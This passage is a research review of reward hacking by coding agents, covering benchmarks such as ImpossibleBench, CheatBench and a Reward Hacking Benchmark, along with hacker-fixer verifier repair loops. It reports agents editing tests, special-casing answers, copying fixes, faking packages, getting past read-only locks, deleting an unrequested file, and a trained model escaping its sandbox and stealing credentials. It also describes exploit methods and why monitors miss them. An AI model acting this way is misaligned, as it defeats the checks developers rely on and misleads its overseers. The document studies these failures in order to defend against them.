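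On SWE-bench, the wording had a much smaller effect. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the conflicting tasks under a loose prompt and 54% under a strict one, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 55% and 50%. Perhaps the contradiction is easier to act on in a puzzle, where the model receives the description and the tests together before it starts work. In a large repository, an agent may discover the contradiction only after several failed submissions. The chance to resubmit seems to encourage cheating. Averaged over the models, allowing resubmission raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

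Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. They suggest that an agent may have to understand a complicated codebase even to cheat in it, so the shortcut also takes more effort when the task is hard. The finding complicates the earlier model with three shortcuts, in which harder work makes cheating more attractive.

### Hidden tests and read-only tests

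When Zhong and colleagues hid the SWE-bench tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks.

Cheating was almost certain to fall once the tests were hidden, because an agent that can't see a test can't know which wrong answer it requires. The agent could pass only by luck or by writing code that tolerates several interpretations. The result shows that hidden tests block this kind of cheating, but it provides little evidence about whether the agents stopped trying to cheat.

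Making the tests read-only brought honest performance back up. The researchers restored the tests before scoring, so agents gained nothing by editing them. This helped most with models such as Opus 4.1, whose main shortcut was editing tests, but it did not eliminate special-casing or rigged comparisons. The experiment that best supports careful instructions therefore also supports barriers, and Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding tests or making them read-only where possible.

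### A way to hand the task back

In the ordinary version of the experiment, a failed submission led to another turn. Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task end the run at once by submitting the phrase `flag_for_human_intervention`.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving the models an exit that ended the run lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original tasks fell only slightly. The strict prompt had already told the models to stop if they found a flawed test, but in that version the loop continued even if they objected. The exit made far more difference to GPT-5's cheating rate than the strict wording had.

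The exit had much less effect on Opus 4.1, and nobody has established why. Opus mostly edited tests, so it may have treated a contradictory test as one more thing to fix and seen no reason to ask for help.

Flags can also waste people's time, and a benchmark where every task deserves a flag can't measure how much. Suppose that 2% of a company's tasks are faulty, and its agent flags 90% of the faulty tasks and 3% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 tasks, the agent correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 294, so about three in five flags are false alarms. The company would probably still prefer this to 180 concealed shortcuts, as long as somebody keeps reading the flags.

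Catching shortcuts afterwards is harder. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read transcripts of successful cheating. The two monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case they missed, Opus 4.1 had made its code prefer an outdated setting because the altered test required it, and justified this as backward compatibility. If the agent flags the task instead, the developer doesn't have to see through such explanations.

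### Whether newer models do as they are told

There appears to be no published rerun of ImpossibleBench on 2026 models, but Anthropic has its own impossible coding tasks. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blogger's summary of one of the company's safety reports, gives results for five later Claude models with and without a prompt against cheating. Phan and colleagues tested other recent models on CheatBench, which plants a shortcut in a task that looks possible to do honestly. For example, an agent designing a protein for a promotion test can find a colleague's submission in a nearby folder. The table shows how often each model cheated with and without an explicit instruction not to. The CheatBench figures average ten kinds of task, one of which measures flattery.

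| Model | Test | No reminder | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's impossible tasks | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's impossible tasks | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic's impossible tasks | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's impossible tasks | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic's impossible tasks | 45.0% | 12.5% |
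| GPT-6 Astra | CheatBench | 47.4% | 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | CheatBench | 46.0% | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | CheatBench | 36.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | CheatBench | 74.9% | 58.9% |

Every model in the table cheated less when told not to, and on nearly all the CheatBench tasks the added instruction was just "Don't cheat!" But the size of the effect varies enormously between models, and a developer couldn't have predicted it from the rates without the instruction, which are almost the same for Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The wording also matters. When Phan and colleagues instead asked models to do their own work, Gemini's rate rose to 79.6%. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, records another reversal. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, Opus 4.6's rate was 24.0% without a prompt against cheating and 31.6% with one.

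A developer can also reduce cheating without mentioning it. Phan and colleagues repeated an experiment in which an agent plays chess with access to a chess engine much stronger than itself. The original prompt said the aim was to measure the agent's ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which no agent can do by its own play. They changed only that sentence, to refer to "chess ability with other players", and kept the same opponent. GPT-6 Astra's use of the engine fell from 90% of games to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to none. Each condition had only twenty games, so the figures are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 75 percentage points.

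Agents sometimes recognise a rule and break it anyway. In the protein task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at the colleague's designs, then opened the file with its next command. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a similar case from the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-5.6 Sol considered whether using a certain interface would violate the rules of a security exercise, then chose a different prohibited action. This looks much like a search for the nearest unblocked strategy, except that the rule was only stated, not technically enforced. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on its standard scaffold.

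### Instruction files in real projects

Many developers keep standing instructions in a file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the scaffold loads at the start of a session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) examined how well agents follow these files. They collected 621 versions of such files from 268 repositories, along with 6,541 commits that agents made under them. For each instruction that leaves visible evidence, they generated a script to check whether a commit complied.

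Agents followed the instructions more often than not. However, they followed some consistently and others essentially never, and compliance varied by agent and by kind of instruction. So a developer can't treat an instruction file as a barrier with a known failure rate, because a particular line may work nearly every time or not at all. The study also covers only what ends up in a commit, so it could miss rules that an agent broke while working.

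One remedy is to make the agent account for each rule as it works. *Zoro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that attaches the relevant rules to each step of an agent's plan. To mark a step as finished, the agent must run a command that submits code and tests as evidence that it followed the rules. Across 36 coding sessions, rule-following rose from 51% to 80%.

Zoro turns an instruction into something like a forcing function, but a fairly soft one, because the agent supplies the evidence itself and learns about the commands from another instruction file. Zoro is probably good enough to counter the forgetfulness that Ma and colleagues' interviewees described, where rules lose their influence as a session goes on. It would be much weaker against an agent trying to get the step counted as finished whether or not it had done the work.

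An instruction can also explain what a barrier is for. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) gave three models a task that required editing a file that turned out to be read-only. Without a written rule about read-only files, the models tried to get around the protection in 87% to 94% of cases. With a rule against editing or unlocking such files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to in 100 cases each, while Kimi K3 tried in 13. Another model simulated the user and the computer, so the rates may differ on a real machine, and zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Even so, the contrast suggests that most of these agents had mistaken the lock for a fault, much as Grout feared honest users would misread a device with too many safety locks.

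### Overreach and the wording of a request

An agent can also do damage by doing more than the user asked. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but an old-looking one called `.env.old` holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products they tried deleted that file. The agent gains no credit from the extra deletion, so this isn't a shortcut, but it also depends on how well the agent works out limits the user hasn't stated. Rashidi found that none of the access-control research in his survey deals with this problem.

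Qu and colleagues wrote 76 tasks in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. They ran both versions in Claude Code. Removing the paragraph raised the rate of overreach from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

The 17.1% comes from those 76 tasks, which the researchers chose by hand, and they describe the difference as an upper bound. In a wider set of 500 tasks, where they varied several other features at the same time, the wording changed GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. A sentence about scope is still worth writing because it takes almost no effort, but it will often make only a small difference.

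The scaffold mattered more than the wording. On the 500 tasks, agents overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed about as many tasks as the others, although its figures leave out runs that timed out.

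This is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to stop and ask, but here the pauses come from the scaffold, not the model. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the other products, because the researchers ran the tests with permission checks disabled. OpenHands differs from those products in other ways too, so the pauses may not account for the whole gap.

### What training rewards

Instructions have to work on a model whose habits training has already shaped. In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on what happens when training rewards cheating. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) took a model that had only been pretrained on text and gave it information about reward-hacking methods through specially written documents or prompts. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones it could cheat on.

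As the researchers expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage work in Claude Code, including the study's own code. After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, though more varied safety training did work.

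Another remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned the shortcuts, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general when it is rewarded for breaking one, and a shortcut it has permission to take breaks no rule.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that forbidding the shortcuts during training made matters worse. The ImpossibleBench result, which seems to point the other way, concerns ordinary use. An unenforced ban is riskier in training than in use, where it can only influence what the agent does next. If a model in training ignores the ban, cheats and gets the reward, training reinforces the disobedience along with the shortcut.

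Anthropic researchers did the same on a larger scale in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating. In simulated security exercises, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training made no unauthorised attacks.

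The model seemed to have learned a general aim of satisfying whatever was grading it, as well as particular tricks. It appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader or reward for misbehaving, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. They deliberately chose vulnerable environments, so the results indicate what unchecked reward hacking can do, not how an ordinary model behaves. But the results are still evidence against relying on a sandbox alone, because this model treated the sandbox as another obstacle to getting the grade.

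### Closing loopholes during training

People who favour removing the option can reasonably reply that if agents learn to cheat during training, barriers can do the most good there. A shortcut that earns no reward gives training nothing to reinforce. MacDiarmid and colleagues list preventing reward hacking among the remedies that worked. After a series of security incidents in 2026, Anthropic renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour, and it suspects that updated environments explain an improvement it had measured.

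This weakens the claim that a barrier doesn't change the agent's aim. The claim is true of a finished model in a developer's scaffold, but a barrier during training can affect which aim the model learns. For instance, separate grading during training could keep an agent from forming the habit of altering the tests.

Gaps in a training barrier also do more harm. Tests that miss a special-cased answer leave a developer with one bad function, but in a training run they reward special-casing again and again. Qi and colleagues consider reward hacking very hard to eliminate from large training runs and expect eliminating it to get harder as models improve.

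Closing loopholes also doesn't teach an agent to report a blocked task, because an agent that reports the problem and an agent that keeps failing both score zero. A simple calculation shows what would have to change. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, and the agent thinks a task is faulty with probability b. Honest work succeeds with probability p if the task is sound, and never if it is faulty. A shortcut earns c points on average. A correct report earns r and a false alarm costs k. Training then favours reporting when

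br − (1 − b)k > (1 − b)p and br − (1 − b)k > c.

If r is zero, reporting is never the best option. If r is positive and false alarms carry no penalty, the agent may report difficult tasks to avoid the work. Suppose b = 0.9, p = 0.8, and r and k are both 0.5. Reporting is then worth 0.40 and honest work 0.08. If the shortcut is worth 0.6, training favours cheating despite the reward for reporting. If the developers close enough loopholes to lower the shortcut's value to 0.2, training favours reporting. On these invented numbers, the developers need both the barrier and the reward for stopping.

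To give such a reward, developers have to know which tasks are faulty, so they could make some faulty on purpose, as Zhong and colleagues did. Anthropic has added a security exercise with no permitted solution to the tests it runs before releasing a model. If developers used similar tasks in training, a model might learn to recognise the planted faults and report only those.

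## Does closing a route reduce cheating or move it?

The three views differ on what happens when a developer closes one of an agent's shortcuts. People who favour removing the option expect total cheating to fall, because an agent that loses an easy shortcut will usually do the work instead. Sceptics expect most of the cheating to move to the routes that are still open. On the third view, the result depends on the agent. One that is set on passing will look for another shortcut, while one that has learned to report a blocked task will stop.

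*Displacement* is a convenient word for cheating that moves from one route to another. Let C be the fall in cheating by the closed routes, and O the rise in cheating by all the others. The share displaced is

d = O / C,

and total cheating falls by C − O. If d is 0, the barrier removes the cheating it blocks, and if d is 1, the barrier only moves it. To measure d, a researcher has to count cheating by every route, with and without the barrier, on the same tasks. Most experiments on coding agents count less than that.

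### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

The best evidence that barriers reduce cheating comes from Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026). It covers 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, none newer than late 2025. Its tasks can all be solved honestly, unlike those in ImpossibleBench. An agent might clean a dataset and train a small model on it, find the cause of a fault in server logs, speed up a program, or rebuild a dataset from fragments. Each kind of task has six steps, which the agents did either singly or in chains. The prompt contains nothing about cheating or monitoring.

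Thaman scored each run twice. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the right answer and decided whether the agent had succeeded. A separate program then went through the log of commands and file accesses, looking for six kinds of exploit:

- using answers left lying near the task
- tampering with the evaluation
- skipping steps or inventing their results
- satisfying a lax check on the output's format
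- hard-coding the visible cases
- disrupting the grading

A run can therefore succeed and still count as cheating. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to pick out identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. Searching the log takes about eight tool calls, but o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. When Thaman removed the file, o3 searched the log, as people who favour removing the option would expect.

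Thaman made four changes to harden the environment, first one at a time and then together. *Protected boundaries* kept the grading files out of the agent's reach and rejected malformed output. *Reduced file access* removed everything the task didn't need, including the precomputed answers. *Step verification* checked that each step's output followed from its inputs. *Randomised outputs* varied file names or added a code that each step had to pass to the next.

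| Change | Runs with an exploit | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Protected boundaries | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Step verification | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Randomised outputs | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

Hardening barely changed the success rate, which was 83.2% before and 82.8% after, a difference that could easily be chance. So most of the agents that lost a shortcut must have been able to do the work without it.

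The combination did better than any single change mainly because the changes cover different exploits. Removing a file of answers doesn't stop an agent from inventing the results of a training run, and a check on the training step doesn't catch a correct answer that the agent copied. But the four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 6.5 there were to remove, so some of the changes must have blocked the same exploits.

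If the four changes had worked independently, each removing its usual share of whatever the others left, about 1.3% of runs would have contained an exploit, but only 0.8% did. Displacement could explain the gap. An agent that loses only the file of answers might invent a result instead, and that second exploit disappears only when both routes are closed. But the gap could also arise without displacement if the changes overlap less than chance would suggest.

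These results are much harder to reconcile with complete displacement. If agents had moved to another route each time one was closed, the total would have stayed roughly unchanged, but two of the changes each cut it by more than a third. With all four changes in place, d would be 0.8/6.5, or about 12%, even if every remaining exploit had moved from a closed route.

That limit applies only to exploits that the log-reading program recognises. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 47 of the flags, then checked 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits. Finding none in 50 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, almost as high as the whole baseline. If hardening had pushed agents towards a trick the program doesn't recognise, the results would look like a fall in cheating. The success rate makes this less likely, because an agent that faked its work in a new way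 would usually fail the recomputation, although one that found a new source of correct answers would pass.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) has the same problem. It plants known shortcuts in its tasks so that every recorded use is genuine, but it misses any shortcut that its designers didn't plant. The cheating rates it reports are therefore lower bounds, and an agent that moved from a planted shortcut to an unplanted one would appear to have stopped cheating.

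Thaman's unhardened baseline imitates common practice, in which graders and answers are often stored where the agent can read them. Thaman says it contains no planted exploits, but it did contain decoy files that the hardened version lacked. Some of the fall in cheating may therefore come from removing decoys that an ordinary project wouldn't have.

### Harder tasks, same exploits

Thaman also made a hard version of each step, with up to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. A successful honest run took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12, while the available exploits stayed the same. The cheating rate did not fall for any of the 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%, and o3 from 11.8% to 19.6%. Either Claude result alone could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain the pattern across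 all 13 models.

The model with three shortcuts predicts this when honest work becomes harder. ImpossibleBench found less cheating on harder tasks, but those tasks probably made cheating harder too, whereas Thaman held the shortcuts fixed.

The result supports the sceptics on one point: an agent that never cheats on easy tasks may still cheat on hard ones. But the comparison didn't involve closing a route, so it provides no direct evidence that closing one moves cheating elsewhere. Effort may not be the whole explanation, since a longer run gives an agent more chances to come across a shortcut. The hardening results are an average over all tasks, so they don't show how well the barriers held on the hard ones.

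In longer chains, the rate of cheating rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent can't check, because the grader uses data the agent never sees. Thaman suggests that agents are more tempted to cheat when they can't tell whether their work is good enough. If so, hiding a test could stop an agent from copying the answer but make it more likely to fake the work. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of chain length, because chains that reach the hidden check are also longer.

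### Two models with the same base

How much an agent searches probably depends on its training. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly by imitating worked examples, cheated in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, where training strengthens whatever earns a reward, cheated in 13.9%. The difference was similar in all four kinds of work.

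This is strong evidence that something in the later training made R1-Zero more prone to cheat. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because all of the later training differed, and it covers only one pair of models. Thaman finds differences in the same direction at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the models in those comparisons also differ in ability and data. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to frequent cheating, since the two Claude 4.5 models were trained with it and had no recorded exploits on the standard tasks.

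The barriers seem to have worked on the models that cheated most, as well as on those that rarely did. Five models trained heavily with reinforcement learning (o1, o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and R1-Zero) account for about four-fifths of the exploits in the model-by-model results. If their share was similar in the hardening experiment, their exploits must have fallen by at least 85% to produce the overall reduction of 88%.

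### Cursor's audit

On SWE-bench and its successors, the most valuable shortcut is the published fix, which stays in a copied repository's history unless the benchmark's designers remove it. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, write that this leak was reported in SWE-bench in 2025 and then in its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the history from after each task's starting point. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch did the same for its own runs and also blocked network access.

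Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, measured how much agents gained from the leak and the open web. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that a second model reviewed 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without access to the pass/fail results. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Looking the fix up on the web was much more common than finding it in the repository's history.

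Cursor then sealed the history and blocked internet access, except to software package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points, Composer 2.5 lost 7.5, and the GPT models lost about 1 to 4.

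The drop in score after a route is closed doesn't measure how much a model cheated before or how much it still cheats. If the audited runs are the ones that scored 87.1%, Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix and passed on about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by 14 points, so it seems to have still passed roughly three-quarters of those tasks after the barrier was added. Dan and colleagues saw something similar when they blocked GitHub, the site that hosts most of these projects. A leading model had copied the published fix on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them without access to the site.

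An agent may still pass after losing access to the fix it had been copying. It may be able to do the work itself and have looked up the answer because that was quicker. It may remember the fix from training. Or it may have found the fix somewhere else, such as in a later release from one of the package registries that Cursor left open. Jain reports no matching audit of the sealed runs, so the amount of cheating that moved to another route could be anywhere from none to substantial.

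Opus 4.6's tiny drop is ambiguous for the same reason. Jain takes it as a sign that older models cheat less, which is plausible. But a model that looked up answers it didn't need would also lose very little. Some of the larger drops may not be due to cheating, because honest developers also read old commits and online documentation.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It makes Composer, and Jain's article recommends the company's private benchmark over public ones. Still, the results include one that is unflattering to Cursor, since Composer had the largest drop of any model on SWE-bench Pro. Jain also reports that attempts to cheat became more frequent when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. So the amount of cheating a barrier has to block depends partly on the instructions.

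### What agents try next

Poolside, an AI company, saw agents move from one route to the next. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that a model in training improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. It had been finding fixes in the repository history. After the team cleaned the history, agents looked for the project on GitHub. Once GitHub was blocked, they tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries.

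This closely resembles the search for the nearest unblocked strategy, and Adams and colleagues concluded from it that patching alone can't make any environment with web access safe. But they don't report how often agents cheated after each patch, and some of the later attempts to cheat failed, so total cheating might have fallen a great deal even though the agents kept trying.

Attempted cheating is easy to confuse with successful cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* describes an environment from which the answer had been completely removed. Nearly every model still looked for it, mostly on the hardest problems, and some searched the repository's history, then its underlying storage, and then the rest of the file system. Judged by the number of attempts, the barrier would seem to have failed, even though there was no answer to find.

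*The Verification Horizon*, a paper from the team behind the Qwen models, provides evidence on both. The team cleaned the histories of its training environments and blocked the network on tasks that didn't need it. The agent still searched the history in 21% of runs, but those runs passed slightly less often than average. Agents evidently keep trying a closed route out of habit. The agent retrieved a solution from some other source in only 4% of runs, and 72% of those passed, compared with 60% overall. However, the team didn't compare the same tasks before and after the cleaning, so the results don't show whether the agent turned to other sources because the history had been cleaned.

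Dan and colleagues come closest to counting how much cheating moves when a route is closed, using a benchmark of finished agents. With the network open, 25 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own repository. Closing the network stopped this, but a few agents then fabricated software packages that they couldn't download. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so on three tasks, and Opus 5 and a model called Inkling did so too. Work that relied on the fakes passed in the agent's own sandbox but failed when the researchers graded only the submitted changes in a clean environment.

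Some cheating did move, but apparently on a handful of tasks, and a second barrier caught it. Some of those cases may not be cheating that moved, because an honest agent that needed a package had no reason to fake one until the network was closed. Closing the network may have created the reason for the shortcut, as some machine guards did in German workshops.

Stronger access controls also don't fix weak tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that 23 of 100 sampled tasks from the repaired SWE-bench Pro still accept a wrong fix. One such fix is a table of the 16 queries that the tests use. The benchmark would count these fixes as honest successes if agents submitted them, though this result doesn't establish that they do.

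File locks have the same gap. In ImpossibleBench, making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from special-casing the answers. In CircumEval, a 2026 evaluation of three coding agents, the agents got around read-only files in 89% to 100% of runs when the source code was locked and in 40% to 94% when the tests were.

### Closing routes during training

In the most direct test of displacement, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems with incomplete tests that it could fool in three ways. They paused training when the model was cheating on about 40% of problems and made several copies of it. For three of the copies, they closed two of the three routes, leaving a different one open in each, and then resumed training without telling the model.

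After another 60 training steps, the copies were using the remaining route on 61%, 54% and 49% of problems. That route accounted for 85% to 91% of each copy's cheating, so total cheating was between 54% and 72%. In the original run, with all three routes open, cheating levelled off at about 65%. Closing two of the three routes therefore did little or nothing to reduce total cheating, and d was close to 1.

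This is nearly the opposite of Thaman's result, probably because of what happens after the route closes. A finished agent gets one run, and if it doesn't find another shortcut that takes less effort than the work, it does the work. During training, the agent can keep trying until it finds another shortcut, which training then reinforces. A partial barrier can therefore be worthwhile around a finished agent, but a barrier in training has to cover nearly every route to do much good.

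Some features of the experiment made displacement more likely. The researchers closed routes only after the model had learned to cheat, and they knew that an effective route remained open. They also tested only one small model, and its copies might have behaved differently if the open route had been hard to use. But a developer who patches a training environment after noticing a problem is in much the same position.

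When Beigi and colleagues instead rewarded another copy of the model for passing the complete tests, cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After they restored the faulty tests, cheating returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The model still knew about the gaps even though it had stopped using them, so cheating could return very quickly if a developer accidentally reopens a route.

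The kind of patch also matters. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulated institutions, such as a drug-patent system, in which a model looked for loopholes and the researchers added rules against the ones it found. The model kept finding new loopholes through 100 rounds. Many of the rules banned the visible form of an exploit without fixing the faulty reward, so the model could obey the wording and keep using the same basic trick.

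The Qwen team tried penalising cheating during training instead of only closing routes. A monitor checked each run for signs of known shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found them, and the team added new patterns as they appeared. On three benchmarks, the share of runs that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The same monitor was used to penalise shortcuts and to measure how common they were, so if the model had learned a shortcut the monitor didn't recognise, runs that passed by using it would be counted as clean.

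Developers can look for the unknown routes before the model finds them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained on similar repair tasks, describes using a separate agent to attack each training environment. The agent found many routes that the team's clean-up had missed and that the team had never seen in training. The team kept closing these routes and rerunning the agent until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. This should leave few routes for cheating to move to if the agent searches at least as well as the model in training, but a model that becomes better at searching may find routes the agent missed.

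## Do barriers hold against stronger agents?

A barrier that stops every shortcut a developer has seen may still fail against an agent that searches better, or against one that can read the test it has to pass. Two quantities matter here. Let a be the share of runs in which an agent tries to get past a barrier, and g the share of those attempts that succeed. The agent then gets past the barrier in a share of runs equal to

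a × g.

A more capable agent can raise g by finding routes that weaker agents miss, while training and instructions mostly affect a. Few experiments measure both. Researchers who study *hardening* (changing a task or its verifier so that shortcuts stop earning credit) usually order the agent to cheat, which pushes a close to 1, and report g as the *attack success rate*. Researchers who study behaviour often leave a gap open on purpose, so g is close to 1, and count how often agents use it.

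### How many benchmark tasks agents can cheat on

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the tasks without doing the work. The models could not see the tests' source code. After a judge model discarded the runs that had solved the task honestly, 323 tasks (16%) had at least one working exploit.

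Many tasks had several shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to set up a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. Some agents built empty software packages with the right names, some started a dummy process with the right name, and some replaced the program that lists screen sizes with a script that printed the three expected answers. If only one of these shortcuts were blocked, agents could still use the other two.

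In October, Zeng and colleagues counted more cheatable tasks, 409 of 1,860 (22%). This looks like a recount, not a second audit, because both papers report the same 3,632 cheating runs by the same three models. The whole difference comes from the Terminal-Bench family, where the number of cheatable tasks rose from 85 to 171, perhaps because the papers counted tasks with multiple versions differently. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the share rose from 15% to 53% of 89 tasks, so neither figure deserves much weight by itself.

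Both figures are also probably too low, because a task counts as safe if three models failed to cheat on it without seeing the tests. Zeng and colleagues later gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, and it cheated successfully on 87% of them, although this was a different selection of tasks.

### The hacker-fixer loop

The June study's main contribution is a way to repair verifiers automatically. Three language models take turns:

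1. The *hacker* gets up to three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, the *fixer* studies what it did and edits the verifier to reject that exploit.
3. The *solver* attempts the task honestly against the edited verifier. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and tells the fixer why.

The hacker then attacks the new version. The loop ends after three failed attacks in a row or after ten rounds. Without the solver, the fixer could stop all cheating by rejecting everything, just as a scaffold could prevent every shortcut by permitting no actions.

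Zhong and colleagues made two additions. The first lets the hacker read the verifier's source code, to compensate for the hacker being weaker than the agents the verifier will face later. This helped on KernelBench, a benchmark where agents write fast code for graphics chips and the score is the reference program's running time divided by that of the agent's code. One hacker saw in the source that it could raise its score by slowing the reference program, and obtained a reported speed-up of nearly 94,000 times. None of 49 attackers without the source found this exploit. The second is a shared store of repairs, so that a fix for one task can reach others that use the same code.

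Gemini 3 Flash both hacked the verifiers and repaired them. The researchers then tested the repaired verifiers against a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they told it to carry out exploits that others had documented, its success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. When it had to find its own exploits, the rate fell from 76% to 0% on KernelBench and from 39% to 17% on Terminal-Bench.

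### One shared verifier or many different ones

All 100 KernelBench tasks in the study use the same verifier, which compiles the submitted code, compares its output with the reference program's, and times both. A repair for one task therefore works for all of them. The fixers contributed 171 changes from 45 tasks to the shared store. The researchers tested the finished verifier on a matrix multiplication task. Every repair in that verifier came from work on 13 other tasks.

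Terminal-Bench has no equivalent. One task might ask for a working display and another for a repaired Python library, and each has its own tests. A fixer can reuse improvements to the common set-up code across tasks, but it has to find most of the flaws in each task's tests separately, within ten rounds.

The kind of attack probably matters too. All eight documented Terminal-Bench exploits tamper with the grader's surroundings, as did the agent that swapped the download utility before the tests arrived. The June loop repaired the tests, which does little good if the agent has already altered the machine they run on. The October study supports this explanation. When its researchers tried the same eight exploits with Opus 5, 82% of attacks still succeeded after hardening if grading stayed on the agent's machine, compared with 5% if grading moved elsewhere.

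The fall to zero on KernelBench is also less impressive than it looks. The researchers generated 133 attacks with documented exploits and 49 without hints, then scored the same submissions against each version of the verifier. The old attacks all stopped working, but the attackers had no chance to respond to the repairs. Zeng and colleagues did test fresh attackers after their own hardening run, and success without hints was still 0% for both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The zero success rate therefore seems to hold for agents that cannot read the verifier.

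### Repairs that reject honest work

Zhong and colleagues saved effort on KernelBench by replacing the solver model with a single stored solution. That solution didn't use PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, even though the task instructions demonstrate it. When the fixer blocked this function along with the exploits, the stored solution still passed, so the loop accepted the repair. The final verifier rejected every attack, but it also rejected every honest solution from both models that tested it.

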